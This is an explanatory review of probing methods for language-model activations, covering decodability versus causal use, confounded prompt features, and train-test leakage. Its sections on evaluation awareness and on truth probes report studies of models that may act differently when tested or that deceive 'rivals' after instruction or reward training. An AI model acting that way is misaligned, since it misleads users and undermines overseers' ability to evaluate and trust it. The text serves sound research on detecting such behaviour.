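Ravulapalli and colleagues gave the model prompts that each listed eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and then "The task for [noun] is:". The pairs were new in every trial, so the model could not have learned them in training. They took the highest-scoring of 25 possible action words as the model's answer. They also trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token to predict the correct word, using a third of the trials for training, a third for choosing the layer, and the rest for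 testing.

They then looked only at test trials that the model got wrong. Their baseline was 12.5 percent, for guessing among the eight words in the prompt, which is stricter than the 4 percent for guessing among all 25 words. Two of the original 16 models made too few mistakes to measure. Across the other 14, the probe beat the baseline by 19.6 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.1 to 29.6. The probe's median accuracy was 29 percent and its highest was 65 percent, for OPT-1.3B, but it was below the baseline for two models.

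A probe might beat the baseline by detecting whichever action word was most prominent or most recent. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight nouns in turn. A probe that used only the list would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The probes beat that by 37 points on average, so they were using information that depended on the noun in the question.

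The next step was to steer the model towards the probe's answer. Let $\mu_c$ be the average activation for action word $c$, $e$ the word the model chose and $\hat{c}$ the word the probe chose. The intervention was

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e \rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5$$

and left the activation unchanged when the model and the probe agreed. This used no correct labels at test time. On a version of the task with six pairs, it raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average. The largest gain was in Pythia-1.4B, which went from 32 to 75 percent. Random directions of the same size repaired between 2 and 18 percent of the wrong answers. Steering had a cost too: depending on the model, it spoiled between 3 and 36 percent of the answers that had been right.

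Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show that a probe can recover the correct label when the model answers wrongly, even if no information about the label was lost between the activation and the output scores. Suppose the correct label $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model's final activation encodes it exactly. Let the model give label 0 a score of 0 and label 1 a score of $Z - 2$, which is either $-2$ or $-1$. The model picks the label with the highest score, so it always answers 0 and is wrong whenever $Z = 1$. A probe on the activation gives the correct label in all those cases. But $Z$ can be recovered from the scores too, because label 1 scores $-1$ only when $Z = 1$.

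The fair test therefore compares a probe on the final activation with a second classifier trained on the model's scores for the candidate words. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on Pythia-1.4B, with separate templates for training, validation and testing. On 193 errors from the fully trained model, they detected no advantage for the activations. The probe got 14.0 percent right, and the classifier on the scores got 18.1 percent.

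Neither figure is far from the 16.7 percent expected from guessing among the six words in the prompt. In another experiment on the same model, a probe at a layer chosen in advance recovered the correct word in 95.3 percent of the failed trials. The two tests differ in layer, amount of training data and template, so the gap can't be attributed to the new wording alone. But it does show how much the size of this effect can depend on the set-up.

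Ravulapalli and Chadha also repeated the repairs on versions of Pythia-1.4B saved during its training. At step 8,000, steering towards the correct word fixed 239 of 298 errors, but steering towards the probe's word fixed only 56 and slightly lowered accuracy over all trials. At step 143,000, steering towards the correct word fixed 241 of 271 errors, and steering towards the probe's word fixed 174. So the intervention could already change answers at step 8,000, but the probe was poor at identifying the correct word. Better probes may explain the later improvement, but the layer also differed between versions, and the saved totals aren't enough to separate these causes.

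Probes have also recovered correct information on other tasks when the model answered incorrectly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value in 73.9 percent of the trials where the model chose the wrong one, compared with about 2 percent by chance. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models fictional evidence that contradicts common sense, such as evidence that smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about it. A probe trained only on questions where the evidence agreed with common sense recovered the answer supported by the prompt at least 96.9 percent of the time in each of eight models. The models themselves answered correctly between 35 and 52.5 percent of the time.

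### The case for requiring interventions

The main argument for interventions is Belinkov's objection that a probe's score can't show what the model's predictions depend on. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, demonstrate this on a task simple enough that we can tell what information the model needs. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. To choose the next closing bracket, a model must find the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed. It doesn't need the nesting depth, which in "([{}])" runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. A probe could still predict the depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values in the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions the probe read had no effect on the model's accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket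 to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about one.

A probing study of these models might well have reported that they work by tracking depth. But calling this information "unused" may be too strong. When Sharma and colleagues intervened inside the attention calculation instead, they found signs that the depth and distance directions help the models attend to the right bracket.

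A probe may also read a mixture of information the model uses and information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They ranked the features twice, first by how closely each matched the probe's direction and then by how much the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on it. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common.

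Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random sets flipped 1 percent. Most of the flips were from "True" to "False", regardless of the facts, so the shared features influenced the answer without making the model more honest.

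Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) state this as a general rule in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. A study that only observes activations can support claims about association, but a claim about what changes the output needs an intervention. They compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method had established. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than bad experiments, since researchers often use words like "encodes" without intending a causal claim.

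The rule is right about claims of use, but some purposes don't need such claims. Ravulapalli and colleagues also used their probe to detect errors, by checking whether it disagreed with the model's answer. This separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did, by 0.079 in AUROC. A detector like this is useful if it works on the prompts it will meet, whether or not the model uses what it reads. (It had no clear advantage over another simple signal, the spread of the model's probabilities across the possible answers.)

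### What an intervention inherits from its template

Different interventions can give conflicting evidence about whether a model uses a direction. Ding and Zhang removed the direction that separated "yes" from "no" in their common-sense questions. This reduced the divergence between the model's outputs for a question and for its reversed version by 96 percent, while removing a random direction barely changed it. By that test, the model uses the direction. But pushing activations along it did not reliably change the answers. Copying the whole activation from a matched common-sense question did, correcting 57 percent of the 42 wrong answers.

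Part of the trouble is that no intervention changes exactly one thing. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) measures how fully an intervention changes its target property, called completeness $C$, and how far it leaves other properties alone, called selectivity $S$. It combines them as

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

which is low if either is low. Doing nothing has perfect selectivity and no completeness, so it scores 0. An intervention with $C = 0.9$ and $S = 0.3$ scores 0.45: it changes its target almost completely, but much of its effect on the output may come from something else.

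Even a better intervention would still depend on the prompts, because the researcher builds it from a template too. In the invented experiment, every liar "looked away" and every honest speaker "looked up". If a steering vector built from those prompts changes the model's answers, the researcher can't tell whether the lying or the word "away" caused the change. Adding an intervention to a confounded probing study can therefore make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

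A template can also contain too few items to show how the model works in general. Earlier patching studies used lists of two or three pairs, such as a person and the food they love, and found that models retrieve a pair by its position in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this with up to 20 pairs, using prompts for which rival explanations predict different answers.

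In a small version of their test, the first prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. The researcher copies the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first. If the activation carries the position of Ann's pair, which is second, the model should answer "jam", from the second pair in the first prompt. If it carries the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the first prompt. If it carries a pointer to the second prompt's answer, the model should answer "pie".

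With 20 pairs, position explained the model's answers well only near the start and end of the list. In the middle it explained about 20 percent of them, and the name and the pointer explained more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then used each explanation to predict the model's output probabilities. Predictions from position alone had a similarity of 0.44 to the model's actual probabilities, which was worse than the 0.50 from assuming every item was equally likely. Combining all three explanations raised the similarity to 0.95. The earlier studies had intervened correctly, but they used lists of two or three pairs, where almost every pair is at the start or the end and the positional explanation works.

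The same limit applies to Bogdan and Lindsey. They found the prior-entity slot with four-sentence descriptions that imply each trait, but tested its use with short lists that name each trait outright. In those lists, the word "tall" is at a known place in Alice's own sentence, so a copy elsewhere would add little. When the evidence for a trait is spread over four sentences, the model may rely more on what later tokens carry. The interventions therefore support the claim that, in short lists, this model doesn't use the prior-entity slot to say whether anyone is tall, but they leave open whether it does so in the descriptions.

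Joshi and colleagues likewise limit such claims to the conditions tested. Researchers can widen those conditions by building the intervention from one set of wordings and testing it on another. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) averages activations over prompts with three phrasings and inserts the average into a prompt with a fourth. The interventions still worked, so they did more than move wording between nearly identical prompts. For the slot study, a similar test would take the direction for "the previous character is tall" from the short lists, add it to activations in the longer descriptions, and ask the same four questions.

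## When a feature of the prompt always accompanies the label

A prompt feature and a label are completely coupled when they go together in every training example, as in the invented experiment where every liar "looked away" and every honest speaker "looked up". They are partially coupled when they go together more often than chance but not always. If half the examples are lies and half the speakers look away, the share of examples in which a liar looks away or an honest speaker looks up measures the coupling. This share is 100 percent when the coupling is complete and 50 percent when there is none.

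### Two cells out of four

Lying and gaze can combine in four ways, but the invented experiment trains the probe on only two of them:

| | "looked away" | "looked up" |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | training | absent |
| Honest report | absent | training |

Let $L$ be $+1$ for a lie and $-1$ for an honest report, and let $G$ be $+1$ for "looked away" and $-1$ for "looked up". Suppose the activation carries both, and the probe computes a score that is positive when it predicts a lie:

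$$s = aL + bG$$

In the two training cells $G = L$, so the score is $(a+b)L$ and training can determine only the sum $a + b$. A probe that reads only lying ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) and one that reads only gaze ($a = 0$, $b = 1$) give the same score on every example from those cells, so a larger dataset of the same kind can't distinguish them. In the absent cells $G = -L$, so the score is $(a-b)L$ and the two probes' scores have opposite signs.

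The values of $a$ and $b$ that training produces depend on how far each property shifts the activation. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train a probe, which favours properties that shift the activation further, because the probe can read them with smaller weights. Suppose the gaze shifts the activation three times as far as the lying does, so that the two coordinates are $L$ and $3G$. The smallest weights that give scores of $\pm 1$ in the training cells are 0.1 and 0.3, which makes $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$. A lie told by someone who looked up then scores $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so the probe classifies it as honest.

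Because of this coupling, the researcher can draw the wrong conclusion from either of two tests. If they test the probe on more prompts from the training cells, it scores 100 percent, and they may report that it detects lying when it mostly detects gaze. If they test it on the absent cells, it gets every prompt wrong, and they may conclude that the model doesn't represent lying there, although $L$ is present in every activation.

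### A few exceptions may not be enough

A probe can keep relying on a cue that only partly tracks the label, even though it gets the exceptions wrong during training. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) show why. The penalty on large weights makes a probe favour directions along which the activations vary most, even when another direction separates the classes better.

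In one simulation, each of 1,000 training examples contained a real feature, a cue and coordinates of random noise. The real feature was enough to classify nearly all the examples correctly. The cue agreed with the label in 90 percent of them and was five times as large as the real feature. The probe relied heavily on the cue, and when there were enough noise coordinates, it used them to memorise the other 10 percent. Its training accuracy therefore didn't reveal the problem, but it did badly on new data in which the cue and label were unrelated.

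Holstege and colleagues propose whitening, which transforms the activations before training so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. On photographs of birds in which species tends to go with background, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words tend to go with one of the labels, it made no clear difference. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance cue, and that the task may partly need it. Researchers who probe language models therefore can't rely on whitening, and it can't help when a feature always accompanies the label, because no training example then distinguishes the two.

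A probe may use other features even when the data favour the intended one. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that a trained probe put some weight on other features in a setup designed to make it learn only the target concept.

### Evaluation awareness and benchmark format

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and several groups have looked for it by training probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The test prompts usually come from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from chat logs. Multiple-choice questions are far more common in benchmarks than in chats, so the label correlates with the prompt's format.

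Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built prompts for all four combinations of context (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or casual). The benchmark-format evaluation prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard sets of exam-style questions. The casual evaluation prompts were the first turns of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations. The casual deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the benchmark-format deployment prompts, Devbunova had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions.

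The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the ShareGPT messages a median of 113, so a probe could have separated them by length. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind with similar lengths.

The probes read the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A "standard" probe trained only on benchmark-format evaluation prompts and casual deployment prompts, the two cells that earlier studies had used. A "paired" probe trained on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe called evaluations at layer 24:

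| Prompts | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was almost perfect on the kinds of prompt it had trained on. On the other two kinds, it classified 0 and 5.5 percent of prompts correctly, far worse than guessing, as the worked example predicts for a probe that relies on the cue. Results were nearly the same at the other layers. Devbunova also had ShareGPT messages rewritten in a formal, academic tone but without a benchmark layout. The standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluations, so it was responding to the layout and not to formal language.

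The effect of format looked smaller in an earlier version of the rewritten prompts because DeepSeek-V3 had sometimes included answers in its rewrites, for example by filling in an "Answer:" field. The standard probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations when those answers were present, but 94 to 95 percent after Devbunova removed them. The answers probably lowered the percentage by making the rewrites look less like the benchmark questions in the training set.

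### Did the paired probe learn the context?

In Devbunova's paired data, a prompt's source still predicts its label perfectly. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT, in its original form or rewritten, and every evaluation prompt comes from somewhere else. Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned to recognise the evaluation context once format no longer predicted the label, but a probe that learned to recognise what ShareGPT users ask about would produce much the same results. The 80/20 split can't rule this out, because the test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. A random split could also put a ShareGPT message in the training set and its rewritten version in the test set.

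The perfect score on MuTual is a reason to suspect this. Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue and describes these prompts as an approximation. Without the reasoning task that follows it in the dataset, an opening line contains little to indicate a test. A probe that classifies 100 percent of such lines as evaluations has probably detected some other feature that reveals which dataset they came from.

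Prompt length is one possible confound. Devbunova matched it only between the two standard cells. The MuTual lines are shorter than the other prompts and the rewritten ShareGPT messages are slightly longer, so in the paired data shorter prompts are more likely to be evaluations. DeepSeek-V3's style is another possible confound, because the model wrote all the benchmark-format deployment prompts and none of the benchmark-format evaluation prompts.

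Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluations. We would expect this from a paired probe that has learned to recognize its training sources, but it isn't decisive, because a plainly worded harmful request can also look like something a real user would send. A better test would be to train the probe on some source datasets and test it on others.

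The labels pose a separate difficulty. Devbunova counts the 94.5 percent as errors because the prompts began as users' messages. But the model receives only the rewritten text, and a question with four lettered options looks like a test, so even a model that really could detect evaluations might treat it as one.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to a range of models and used the models' own judgements instead of a probe. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, had an AUROC of 0.644 on a standard set of chat transcripts and 0.491 on the crossed prompts. It correctly classified over 90 percent of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format. The best model's AUROC on the crossed prompts was only 0.622.

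When asked, Llama itself seems to use benchmark format as a sign of evaluation, so the standard probe may have picked up that association from the model rather than from the training prompts. If the paired probe was detecting the source of the prompts, which nobody had asked the model about, that would also help explain why the probe's results were near perfect while the model's judgement was at chance.

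### The ally and the rival

Coupling risked producing a false finding in Devbunova's experiment, but it can also hide a true one, as in the case Jayabahu (2026) studied in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Two research groups had reported truth probes with AUROCs of about 0.37, below chance, on models that were deceiving. Such a result could be misread as a sign that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

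Jayabahu set up a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then claims to be the model's ally or its rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt changes what the letters mean on every trial, so no letter consistently stands for 1.

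Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is the answer the rules of the game call for. With an ally, the two are always equal. If a researcher trained a truth probe only on ally trials, where the model is honest, relabeling every example with the prescribed answer would leave the training data unchanged. This is what Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, and it also occurs in the lying experiment.

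With a rival the two labels are always opposite, and this fixes how the probe's two possible scores are related. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on a random one where the bit is 0. As a truth probe its AUROC is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

For the prescribed answer, the trials where the true bit is 0 become the positive examples:

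$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_0 = s_1)$$

Adding the two gives the probability that $s_1$ is larger, smaller or equal, which covers every case:

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1$$

This follows from the labels alone and holds for any model and layer. (Jayabahu checked it on 751 combinations of experiment and layer, and the largest deviation was about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.) A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth therefore has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer, so its low score is not evidence that the activations have lost information about the truth.

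### Training on both roles

To test whether the truth could still be decoded from the model's activations, Jayabahu trained a second probe on ally and rival trials together, labelled with the true bit. The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu had trained with rewards until it lied to rivals on every trial. At the final layer, the ally-only probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 on held-out rival trials across three training runs. The probe trained on both roles scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs.

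The second probe had more training data, about 700 examples against about 350 for the ally-only probe, and some of those examples were rival trials labeled with the correct answer. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers of examples. The result shows that a linear probe can still recover the true bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

The second probe is not simply the first with its sign reversed. That would make the cosine between their directions $-1$, but at the final layer it was between 0.53 and 0.59 in four reward-trained models. The second probe also could not be combining the prescribed answer with the user's role. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, and no weighted sum of answer and role gives the right result for all four combinations.

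The probe could, however, be reading a copy of the bit from the system prompt. In the reward-trained Gemma model, it already scored 1.000 by layer 4. Jayabahu therefore made a version in which the model has to work out the bit from a comparison, such as which of two queues is longer. In a Gemma model that was instructed to deceive but not reward-trained, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, so in that model it was not just detecting a copied token. But this model lied on only about 55 percent of rival trials, and no model in this version combined reliable lying with an ally-only AUROC near zero.

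When aliasing is perfect, the training data don't determine how the ally-only probe will behave on new trials. In the main Gemma experiment, the probe ranked rival trials correctly in the early layers and failed only in the later ones. Two other models, from the Llama and Mistral families, had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the true bit. Their ally-only probes had truth AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials, even though the training labels were aliased in the same way.

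### Refitted and frozen probes

When researchers compare a model under several prompts, they can train a new probe for each prompt (refitting) or train one probe and apply it to all of them (freezing). Jayabahu compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the model's weights fixed and using 15 system prompts that told it in different words how to treat rivals. One system prompt was the reference for training the frozen probe, and the other 14 were test conditions. All the probes trained only on ally trials.

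On rival trials, the frozen probe had truth AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 under all 14 system prompts, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Someone who saw only the refitted probes' scores might conclude that some wordings invert the model's representation of the truth. The gap was largest under one system prompt, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly under that prompt, so both would have passed the usual check on a probe.

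The activations changed between system prompts, particularly on rival trials from layer 16 onwards. But the frozen probe still ranked the trials almost perfectly, so the encoding of truth had not disappeared or reversed, despite the refitted probe's score of 0.080. The ally trials were consistent with more than one direction for the refitted probe, and fitting produced one that failed on rival trials.

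A frozen probe can fail because the new task uses a different direction. Jayabahu also applied probes trained on both roles in the original game, without retraining, to the version where the model has to work out the bit. On the reward-trained Gemma model, their AUROC fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. Refitted probes can fail too, because several directions can fit their training data. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe before concluding that a representation has changed.

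### Measuring the overlap between two labels

Lie-detection studies often create their labels by instruction. The researcher tells a model to be honest in half the prompts and deceptive in the other half, then trains a probe to tell the halves apart. The label records which instruction the model received, and the researcher hopes that the probe reads whether it lied. If $d_h$ is the share of trials on which the model lies under the honest instruction, and $d_d$ the share under the deceptive one, Jayabahu shows that instruction and lying agree on a fraction

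$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big]$$

of the trials that call for a lie under the deceptive instruction. In Jayabahu's own game, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8 percent of these trials when told to be honest and on 68.8 percent when told to deceive, so the two labels agreed 78.5 percent of the time. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, and the labels agreed completely.

Obedient models are thus the hardest to study in this way. To tell whether a probe tracks the instruction or the lying, a researcher needs trials where the two differ, and these make up only $1 - \gamma$ of the total. Collecting 25 of them takes about 500 trials at 95 percent agreement and 2,500 at 99 percent, and is impossible if the model always obeys.

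### What crossing repairs

Crossing the factors means including every combination of them, and it lets a researcher separate effects that coupled data leave mixed together. Research on truth probes has a standard example. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", may get negated sentences the wrong way round. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) puts each fact in four forms: affirmative or negated, and true or false. From the average activations over these forms it computes one truth direction for each kind of sentence:

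$$t_A = \overline{AT} - \overline{AF}, \qquad t_N = \overline{NT} - \overline{NF}$$

Here $\overline{AT}$ is the average over affirmative true sentences, $\overline{NF}$ the average over negated false ones, and so on. The sum $t_A + t_N$ keeps what truth has in common across affirmative and negated sentences, and the difference $t_A - t_N$ keeps what reverses under negation. With only affirmative sentences, one can compute only $t_A$, which is half the sum plus half the difference.

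The mixture can change with depth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7 the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variance, and the general direction for about 10 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger. A probe trained on affirmative sentences at an early layer would therefore mostly fail on negated ones, even though later layers represent truth in a form that covers both. Jayabahu's game has the same structure, with the user's role in place of negation.

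Crossing separates only the factors that the researcher thought to include. Devbunova crossed context with format but left context confounded with source. Each added yes-or-no factor doubles the number of cells, so five factors need 32. Some cells are rare in natural text, so researchers have to create examples for them. This can introduce new artefacts, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 wrote answers into its benchmark questions.

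Even when everything else in a prompt is held constant, a factor still varies together with the words that express it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of framing a task as an evaluation and six ways of framing it as ordinary use, then put identical task texts inside all 36 pairs of framings. Subtracting one framing's average activations from the other's in each pair gave 36 directions for what should be one concept. Directions from the same pair of framings but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while those from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. About 27 percent of the variation was common to all the framings, and most of the rest was specific to particular wordings.

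Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël computed the correlation between model size and how well the direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Changing only the wording of the ordinary framing moved the correlation from $+0.94$ to $-0.82$, reversing the apparent effect of model size. Four models are few for a correlation, but the result wasn't just noise in the test items, since each wording gave a similar slope on separate halves of them. Adding more tasks with the same pair of framings wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the wording would still have matched the label every time.

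Coupling can also return in the test set after researchers remove it from the training set. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described an evaluation or a real user. They tested it on real conversations from the WildChat dataset and on questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer in each of six models. They acknowledge that the two sets of test prompts also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs.

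That is better evidence for the direction than for the score. A direction built from phrases about evaluators and users may also respond to topic or style, and the test set contains many differences in both. Random directions did worse in their control, so not just any direction produces the result, but random directions aren't especially likely to pick up topic or style. The test set Noël used has a similar weakness, since a classifier that only counted words separated its two classes with an AUROC of 0.993. Showing that a direction tracks evaluation requires a test set that also includes casual evaluation prompts and benchmark-format deployment prompts, with evaluation and deployment prompts drawn from the same sources.

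## Repeated words, texts and prompts

Crossing the factors in a prompt set doesn't prevent repetition, which can happen in two ways. A word or fact may occur several times in one prompt and change how the model processes the prompt. A text may also appear in both the training and test prompts, so that the probe can succeed by recognising the text instead of the property. Removing a cue doesn't remove this second kind of repetition. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), balancing the topics in a set of homepages fixed the topic confound, but material from the same snapshot still appeared in both the training and test data. An AUROC of 0.86, compared with an earlier clean estimate of 0.75, was a sign of the leak.

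### Thirty copies of a word

Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gave language models a noun repeated 1 to 30 times and measured the probability that the same noun would come next. In one version, the model continued directly from the copies. In the other, it completed a new sentence placed after them, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

Straight after the block, the noun's probability rose with $N$ and levelled off at about 20 copies in the three models that Wang tried. In the new sentence, it typically rose and then fell. For Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 0.223 after three copies and 0.065 after thirty. Wang ran this version on 13 models and calculated, for each noun $w$, how far the probability had dropped from its peak:

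$$\text{drop}_w = \frac{\max_N P_w(N) - P_w(30)}{\max_N P_w(N)}$$

The average drop was positive in all 13 models, from 0.138 in SmolLM2-1.7B to 0.733 in Qwen2.5-14B.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The maximum includes $N = 30$, so the drop is 0 for a noun whose probability is highest there and positive for any other noun, which makes a positive average almost certain. The average curves are better evidence. With the sentence above, they began to fall before 30 copies in 12 models, and only SmolLM2-1.7B's kept rising. The curves also depended on the sentence. With each of the four other openings in Wang's main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's curve was highest at 30 copies.

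The opening "The word I keep thinking about is" might lead a model to predict a new word, so Wang also tried openings that suggest the repeated word, such as "That word again:", on four models. The average curve still turned downward for all four.

To find the cause, Wang replaced the thirty copies with five other blocks in the same four models. The table gives the noun's average probability in the new sentence:

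| Block before the sentence | ModernBERT-large | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 copies of the noun | 0.260 | 0.062 | 0.109 | 0.042 |
| 3 copies of the noun | 0.294 | 0.121 | 0.124 | 0.027 |
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 30 random nouns | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 30 words related to the noun | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 30 copies of "table" | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

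Reducing the number of copies from thirty to three raised the probability in three models, though the rise for Qwen2.5-7B was within the margin of error. It lowered the probability in OLMo-2-7B, where the probability was highest at ten copies. Related words gave the noun's synonyms a combined probability between 0.10 and 0.32, but raised the probability of the noun itself much less.

Wang concludes that exact repetition causes the fall and that length does not. The table doesn't establish this, because the block with three copies is also shorter, and no block combined three copies with 27 other words. A pilot experiment provides some evidence on length. Its prompts gave the noun once as the answer, followed by up to thirty other words before the model had to supply it. The probability did not rise and then fall as the number of words grew, so length alone doesn't seem to produce the pattern.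 But repeating the noun in these prompts produced drops of only 0.058 to 0.136 in three models and 0.002 in the fourth, so there was little effect to explain.

Wang calls these fill-in-the-blank prompts "probes" but trained no classifier on activations, so the results are output probabilities, not probe accuracy. A noun may become less likely as the next word even though the activations still encode it, just as Bogdan and Lindsey's model encoded traits that it didn't use for some questions. Wang also measured attention for ten nouns. In three of the four models, the last layer's attention to the block increased as the block grew (in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share rose from 0.11 at three copies to 0.47 at thirty), so a lack of attention doesn't explain the fall in probability.

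The experiment does show that more mentions don't necessarily mean a stronger signal at every position. When a prompt mentions a trait ten times instead of once, a probe might read the trait less accurately from the next sentence but more accurately from the last mention. A study that varies repetition therefore needs to probe several positions at each number of mentions and report accuracy for every combination. The number of mentions can also become a cue to the label, for instance if the prompts mention heroes more often than villains.

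### The same text in training and test prompts

A test prompt can be new as a whole and still contain text from the training prompts. Call each labelled activation a row, and suppose that $n$ rows share a text. If a random split sends a fraction $q$ of all rows to training, the chance that a given test row shares its text with at least one training row is about

$$1 - (1-q)^{n-1}$$

With the usual 80 percent for training, this is 80 percent for two rows and 99.8 percent for five.

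Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, tried both ways of splitting. They studied small looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times. Each prompt lists, in shuffled order, the links of a cycle through 16 numbered nodes, followed by five questions of the form "which node is four steps after node 3?". They trained linear probes on the activation just before each answer to predict the nodes passed along the way.

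The 5,000 prompts gave 25,000 questions. Sesodia and colleagues first split these at random, 80 to 20, so almost every test question shared its list of links with a training question. They later used 4,000 whole prompts for training and the other 1,000 for testing. For one trained model, they reported both. They recorded the first layer at which a probe's accuracy was at least 0.5 higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels:

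| Split | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By row (question) | 8 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| By prompt | 8 | 11 | 15 | 16 |

The probes in the row split covered only every fourth layer, which excluded layers 11 and 15. The two splits therefore agree as closely as this spacing allows, although a cut-off of 0.5 might hide a small inflation in accuracy.

Two things probably explain why the leak had so little effect. Questions about the same list usually start from different nodes and so have different answers, so recognising the list isn't enough to answer them. The probe also had only 4,112 parameters, from 256 dimensions and 16 labels, which is too few to memorise 20,000 training questions.

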